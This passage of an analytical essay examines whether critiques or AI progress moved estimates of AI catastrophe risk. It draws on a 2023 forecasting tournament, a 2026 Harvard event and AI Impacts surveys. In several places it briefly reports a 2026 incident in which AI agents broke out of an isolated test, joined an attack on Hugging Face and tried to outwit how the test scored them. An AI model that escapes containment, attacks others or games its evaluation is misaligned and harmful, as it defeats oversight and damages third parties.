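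The six outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a world where AI makes most people's lives miserable. The sceptics evidently didn't think AI was harmless. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robotics would lag behind, and that institutions would be slow to adopt new systems.

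Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of this disagreement to differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, and thought base rates were little help in judging something as new as superhuman AI. A concerned participant said the sceptics asked what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group asked what would have to go right for it to survive. Soares had made the same distinction when he criticised Carlsmith's method.

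The groups also trusted different people. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, one of the most informative was whether at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano, Shah and Soares, would say they had halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said the researchers' change of mind would not affect their own estimates at all. They probably meant that they would take someone's change of mind as a sign of new evidence only if they trusted that person's reasoning.

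### What the small shift implies

If weeks of direct debate barely moved people who already knew the arguments, an essay read once probably moved them less. The study is therefore evidence against critics having caused a large, hidden fall in estimates among committed members of the community. It also makes it less plausible that estimates are high because people don't know the sceptical case, since these participants could explain that case and still rejected it.

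The 2023 study is weaker evidence about smaller effects or other people. If a critique persuaded one reader in ten, a group of eleven could easily include nobody it would persuade. The organisers also chose people who could present the concerned view clearly, and those people had probably thought about it for years and heard the obvious objections. Someone new to the community, or already wavering, might respond differently. A person who had lowered their estimate from 20% to 2% after reading Garfinkel in 2020 would not have qualified for the study's concerned group.

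The sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group, and the additional reading and expert sessions exposed them to the case for high risk. The study therefore tested the sceptics' resistance harder than the concerned group's. The concerned group was also arguing with superforecasters, and many of their objections were about the difficulty of predicting anything so far ahead. Thorstad's distinction between wanting power and seeking it catastrophically, or Garfinkel's account of how engineers choose among systems, might have revealed a different weakness in the concerned group's case. The group might also have been more receptive to a critic from inside the community, given whom it said it trusted.

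Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered them because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention. People may not know in advance what will persuade them, so promises about what would change their minds, like the thresholds for the Future Fund's prizes, may be unreliable.

### Who was right about AI progress

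By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the 2022 forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
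| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The correlation between a participant's accuracy and their estimate of each long-term risk was close to zero. The full results therefore don't support a conclusion the concerned side might hope to draw, that people who saw AI progress more clearly also saw the danger more clearly.

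That result is a weak test of judgement about AI. The accuracy scores also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and clean energy, and someone could predict the price of hydrogen well but still be wrong about whether an AI system will seek power. Both groups were too optimistic about the progress of green technology, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended current trends.

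Because of these errors, people who had deferred to superforecasters, as Carlsmith partly did in 2023, have reason to trust them less about the speed of AI progress. The errors give much less reason to reject the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger once AI arrives. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected powerful AI this century, so learning that it will come sooner would settle only part of their dispute with the concerned group.

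### A Harvard audience hears the case for alarm

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard attended an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares, the most alarmed of Carlsmith's reviewers, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

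In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience the same anonymous questions at the start and end of the event. For one question, people chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers the researchers could match, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

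That makes the change look larger than it was for most people. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. Using the midpoint of each range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after an hour with Soares, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's mean fell from 28.4% to 23.8% after eight weeks of debate with sceptics, which divides the odds by about 1.3.

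People's earlier familiarity with the arguments made a clear difference.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.) These groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved further. The fall among experts comes from only two people, and the categories are based on how people described themselves. Still, the pattern fits the 2023 study, in which people who knew the debate well changed little. It suggests that critiques, too, would most affect readers who had not yet heard the arguments on either side. Such readers seldom publish estimates or answer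 surveys of AI safety researchers.

Persuasion in this setting is weak evidence that the argument is right, and it doesn't show that alarming arguments are more persuasive than reassuring ones. People who attend a talk on a book with that title are unusual, and their median estimate before the event was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People answering the Harvard question also had to assume that almost nothing would restrain AI companies, which removes the consideration that led several concerned participants to lower their estimates in 2023.

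Some of the measured change may not reflect a lasting change of view. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave or ignore the second survey, the matched answers would exaggerate the talk's effect. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, and the number people give at the end may not be the one they later remember as their view, as with Robins after his debate with Shapira.

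### The missing control group

None of the three studies had a control group of similar people who gave estimates both times without taking part. This matters fairly little for an event lasting an hour, because AI news is unlikely to have changed many minds between the two surveys. But a control group that heard an unrelated talk could have shown how many people choose a different range when they answer the same question twice.

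Warnings from prominent researchers and new interest from governments could have lowered or raised participants' estimates during the eight weeks of the 2023 study. If concerned researchers outside the study also went from 25% to 20% in April and May 2023, the debate contributed nothing to the fall. If their estimates rose to 30% because of GPT-4, the sceptics' arguments lowered participants' estimates by much more than the published figures suggest. People selected for extreme views also tend to give less extreme answers when asked again, whether or not anyone argues with them.

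A better test would recruit community members with a range of estimates and randomly assign half to read and discuss a critique immediately and the other half to do so two months later. Both groups would give estimates at the start and again just before the second group began reading. AI news would reach both groups, so any difference between their average changes would come from the critique or from chance, and a large enough sample would make chance an unlikely explanation.

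## Separating the effect of critiques from the effect of AI progress

Nobody has run a randomised trial of a critique, so the effect has to be inferred from estimates that people published for other reasons. If critiques mattered, those estimates should show three patterns. They should have changed soon after critiques rather than soon after news of AI progress. People should have revised their estimates of the chance of catastrophe given AGI, rather than of the chance of AGI itself. And effective altruists' estimates should have changed differently from those of AI researchers, who follow the technology but mostly not the critics.

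### What followed what

The timeline below combines critiques, AI news and dated estimates, and its last rows cover the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In September, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

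| Date | Critiques | AI progress news | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | | | Ord: 10% within a century |
| May–August 2020 | Garfinkel's interview (July) | GPT-3 (May) | Garfinkel: 0.1–1%; AI safety and governance researchers: 10% (August) |
| April–May 2021 | | | Carlsmith: 5% by 2070 (April); Bensinger's respondents: 20% and 30% (May) |
| December 2021 | Reviews of Carlsmith, both sceptical and alarmed | | |
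| April–May 2022 | | PaLM language model and DALL-E 2 image generator (April) | Carlsmith: above 10% (May) |
| June–December 2022 | Grace (dated August, widely read from October) | ChatGPT (November) | AI researchers: 5% (June–August); Beckstead: 15% given AGI by 2070 (September) |
| January–May 2023 | Sempere; essays for Open Philanthropy's contest | GPT-4 (March) | Concerned group in the eight-week study: 25%, then 20%; superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises: 1% (May) |
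| October 2023–February 2024 | Belrose and Pope | | AI researchers: 5% (October); Ord: no large change (February) |
| December 2024 | | | AI researchers: 10% |
| June–July 2025 | titotal on forecasts of AGI | Gold-medal result in mathematics (July) | Robins: 3.38%, then 8% |
| February 2026 | | | Summit attendees: 25%, from any cause |
| June–August 2026 | Thorstad's paper (June) | Attack on Hugging Face (July) | Robins: 17.42% (August) |
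| September 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model | Hubinger: above 10% within a decade |

Carlsmith raised his estimate before Grace or Sempere had published and before ChatGPT came out, so none of these can have caused the change. But the reviews of his report appeared between his two estimates, and PaLM and DALL-E 2 came out the month before he announced the new one. Based on timing alone, either the reviews or the new models could have caused the change. Timing will often leave both explanations open, because developers have released notable models so frequently since 2022 that almost any change of mind will come soon after a release.

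Garfinkel's estimate is easier to interpret. He had been publicly questioning the classic arguments since 2018, and he gave his low range a few months after GPT-3 appeared. AI was progressing quickly at the time, but that would explain his lower estimate only if he had found the progress reassuring, and the reasons he gave were about the arguments.

In late 2022 and early 2023, critiques and AI advances came too close together for dates to separate their effects. ChatGPT came out six weeks after the first detailed reply to Grace. Sempere's essay followed, and then GPT-4, less than four months after ChatGPT. Suppose someone gave 10% in the summer of 2022 and 14.3% a year later, which multiplies their odds by 1.5. AI news may have caused the whole increase while the critiques had no effect, or the news may have tripled the odds while the critiques halved them. Either explanation fits both estimates.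 Only a third estimate, from the six weeks before ChatGPT, could distinguish them. The Rethink Priorities survey of AI governance ran in about those weeks, but its organisers did not publish the risk estimates.

The next few years might have offered a cleaner comparison. *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that people who predict an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, as attention moved to AI's economic promise and risks. If effective altruists had shared that mood, their estimates should have fallen between early 2024 and early 2026 even as models improved, but nobody asked the same group for a probability at both ends of that period.

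Statements made since the attack on Hugging Face are poor evidence of change because they come from people whom journalists or campaigners sought out, most of whom were already worried. One of them, the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, had earlier put the risk at 9% by 2070 when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. SMARTmania reports that he put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10% in an interview released in 2026 by Palisade Research, a campaigning research group. Nanda may have become more worried, since extinction is a narrower event than the one Carlsmith defined and 10% is a lower bound. But the two figures are also close enough to be consistent with no change after five years of critiques and new models.

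### Which part of the estimate moved

If people had separately estimated the chance of AGI and the chance of catastrophe given AGI, both before and after 2022, we could see whether AI news had raised the first estimate or critiques had lowered the second. These changes could cancel out in an overall estimate of catastrophe.

Hardly anyone has published estimates of both when AGI will arrive and the chance of catastrophe if it does, and later updated both. Ord now expects transformative AI much sooner than he did in 2020, but he has not restated his one-in-five chance of catastrophe given AGI. Samotsvety's forecasters raised their chance of AGI by 2100 but did not revisit their estimate of the risk. Beckstead gave both numbers only once, two months before the Future Fund collapsed. Carlsmith comes closest to a usable case. Given his premises, faster timelines alone are unlikely to explain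 the rise in his overall estimate, so his chance of catastrophe given advanced AI probably rose too, whereas the sceptics had argued that it should be lower.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He had earlier put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave no number this time, so he could still hold that estimate and have made the statement only because he expects dangerous systems sooner.

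Even a complete set of estimates could mislead, because AI progress provides evidence about how dangerous AI is as well as how fast it is advancing. SMARTmania reports that investigators of the Hugging Face attack found the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them and then outwit it. A reader might conclude that AI systems are both more capable and harder to control than expected. The evidence can also be reassuring, as when Ord noted how much language models learn about human values from text. So if a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe given AGI falls, a critique may have persuaded them, or they may have seen the models behave well.

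Shorter timelines can also raise the chance of catastrophe given AGI by leaving people less time to prepare. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI would carry a 20% risk if it arrived before 2040 and a 5% risk if it arrived later, when safety research would be further along. At first they think there is a 25% chance that it will arrive before 2040, assuming it arrives at all. Their chance of catastrophe given AGI is

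0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 5% = 8.75%.

New models then persuade them that the chance of an early arrival is 75%:

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 5% = 16.25%.

The figure has almost doubled, although the forecaster has not changed their mind about how dangerous AGI would be at either date. A survey could avoid this problem by asking for the risk if AGI arrived in a particular year, such as 2040.

Some critiques also cross the division. titotal and the prize-winning essay about financial markets both disputed forecasts of when AGI will arrive. If they persuaded readers, they would have lowered readers' estimates of the chance of AGI, but AI news in the same months could have hidden this effect by raising those estimates again.

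### AI researchers as a comparison group

The best comparison group comes from AI Impacts, which also published Grace's critique. Grace led all four of its surveys of AI researchers. The surveys invite people who have published at leading machine learning conferences, and the invitations don't mention risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Few of the researchers are likely to have read Garfinkel or Thorstad, but nearly all must have heard about ChatGPT.

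Respondents to the surveys estimate when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also estimate how likely its long-run effect is to be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Newer questions are directly about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Answers given | Respondents | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence | Median risk |
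|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | 2061 | 5%, extremely bad outcome |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5%, extremely bad outcome |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5%, on this question and the general extinction question |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10%, general extinction question |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) finished collecting answers three months before ChatGPT's release. The next survey, fourteen months later, kept almost all the same questions. Between the two, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date by which researchers expected an even chance that every occupation could be automated moved further, from 2164 to 2116. The median risk estimate stayed at 5%. Well-known scientists had also signed a public warning about extinction from AI in May 2023,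 so the researchers had heard alarming opinions as well as news of progress.

The researchers' steady median is evidence against the view that impressive models make everyone more afraid of catastrophe. It also reduces the chance that the critiques greatly lowered effective altruists' estimates but ChatGPT and GPT-4 hid the effect by raising them. Effective altruists may have reacted to the same models differently than the researchers did, though.

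But neither question was well suited to detecting the effect of faster timelines. The question about extremely bad outcomes assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so an earlier arrival date should barely affect the answer. The general extinction question has no deadline. If a researcher raised the chance of such machines ever arriving from 80% to 90% and thought them just as dangerous as before, a 5% estimate would become 5.6%, which most people would still write as 5%. These results therefore suggest that the news did not change how dangerous researchers thought advanced AI would be, but they show little about whether it raised researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2050 or 2070.

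AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, during the public alarm that followed the attack on Hugging Face, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024, so their answers can't reflect events in 2025 or 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general extinction question. Kestin and Soares report a 2023 median of 5% and mean of 16.2% for the same question.

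The median estimate stayed the same when the expected date moved by thirteen years, then doubled when the date moved by only five. If faster timelines were driving the researchers' estimates, the larger rise should have come in the first period. The researchers may have revised their timelines immediately but taken another year to think through the implications. Or they may have learned something about danger from the models of 2024.

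The increase may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers' odds rose by only 16% when measured by the mean, but more than doubled when measured by the median. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave 10% or more across the three versions of the extinction question in 2024. If two in every hundred had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the answers varied widely, with a quarter of researchers at 1% or below and another quarter at 25% or above.

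The wording of the question had as large an effect as the apparent rise. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in general, and also 5% when the question limited this to the next hundred years. It was 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, even though the general question also covers every such catastrophe. Random assignment rules out a systematic difference between the groups, so the same population can give medians of 5% and 10% in the same month, depending on the wording.

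Changes in who responded are another problem. AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues in 2022 and from six in 2023, so the steady 5% comes from two somewhat different populations. In 2024 about 10% of those invited answered, down from 15% in 2023, and frontier companies were less well represented because their researchers publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cautions that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. An excess of worried respondents probably doesn't explain the 5% median in 2023, though, because AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else.

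Comparing the researchers' change with the movement's can't show whether critiques had an effect, because the surveys cover different periods and asked different questions. Between 2023 and 2024, the researchers' median rose from 5% to 10%, which multiplies the odds by 2.1. Between Bensinger's survey in 2021 and the Summit in 2026, the median among people working on existential risk rose from 20% to 25%, which multiplies the odds by 1.3. These medians suggest that effective altruists became alarmed more slowly than outsiders, as one would expect if critiques had held them back. That pattern disappears with means, where the odds rose by 16% among the researchers and about 20% in the movement.

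A comparison after the summer of 2026 would be more informative, because researchers and effective altruists had by then heard about the same dramatic incidents. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred a slower pace and 34% preferred a faster one. The two surveys may have differed in their questions and in the kinds of researcher they reached. Someone can also want slower AI development because of fraud, unemployment or war without assigning a high probability to extinction.

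### What people should have expected to learn

So far these tests have treated each new AI model as new evidence, but much of what happened after 2020 was foreseeable. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, published two months after GPT-4's release, Carlsmith (2023) argued that people should already be as worried as they expect to be when they see advanced AI up close. If they reason well now, he wrote, they should on average be just as scared when they see GPT-5 or GPT-6 as they were before those models existed.

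The rule behind this is that a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will keep improving quickly for the next three years. They expect to put the risk at 15% if it does and at 5% if progress stalls. Their expected future estimate is

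0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%.

They should therefore say 13% today. If they wait for the new models before raising their estimate, they ignore evidence they already expect to see.

The rule doesn't require rises and falls to be equally likely, and Carlsmith called it a common misconception that people should never be able to predict the direction of their updates. If the same person expected to rise to only 12% after fast progress and to drop to 2% after a stall, the average would be 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%. Their estimate of 10% would then be consistent with the rule even though they would probably raise it, because the less likely fall would be large enough to balance the rise.

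bgarfinkel considered how estimates should change when people first put a poorly understood risk at about 10% and later come to understand it much better. If someone at 10% were going to learn for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, they should expect their estimate to fall to zero nine times in ten and rise to 100% one time in ten. A person who starts at 10% may have been reasonable all along, whether their estimate drifts slowly down or up over the years.

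The size of a rise is better evidence than its direction of whether the earlier estimate was unreasonable. A consistent person at 5% can have at most a one-in-four chance of later reaching 20%, because a one-in-four chance of 20% averages out to 5% even if their estimate falls to zero in every other case. In general, the chance of rising from p to q can't exceed p/q. Carlsmith's rise from 5% to just over 10% had a chance of up to about one half, so it doesn't necessarily mean that his 5% was unreasonable. If Robins's estimate of 3.38% had been consistent, he would have had at most a 19% chance of reaching 17.42%. The same limit applies to sceptics. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that they will one day justifiably put the risk at 5% should already put it at 0.5% or higher.

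One person's steady upward drift is therefore weak evidence of a mistake unless the steps are large. An upward drift among most members of a group isn't much stronger evidence, because they have all seen the same news and might all have been unlucky together. But repeated rises whose size people could have foreseen would suggest that their earlier estimates were too low, given what they knew at the time. The best evidence of such an error is about the speed of AI progress. AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence in every new survey. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, but that AI experts and he himself had underestimated it too.

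Underestimating the speed of AI progress can make an overall estimate of catastrophe too low, but most of the critics disputed how likely catastrophe would be once AGI arrived. If Beckstead should have given AGI by 2070 an 80% chance instead of about 42%, that error alone roughly halved his overall estimate. A critic who thought 15% was too high for the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by then could still have been right.

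Carlsmith's rule also affects how to interpret estimates made after ChatGPT's release. Someone who had long expected systems like it had little reason to raise their estimate when it appeared, so a steady estimate in 2023 doesn't show that a critique had offset the effect of the release. Someone who became more worried may have started taking seriously an argument they had accepted years before, because the technology now seemed real to them. The old argument would then be their reason for changing their mind, even though the release prompted them to do it at that time.
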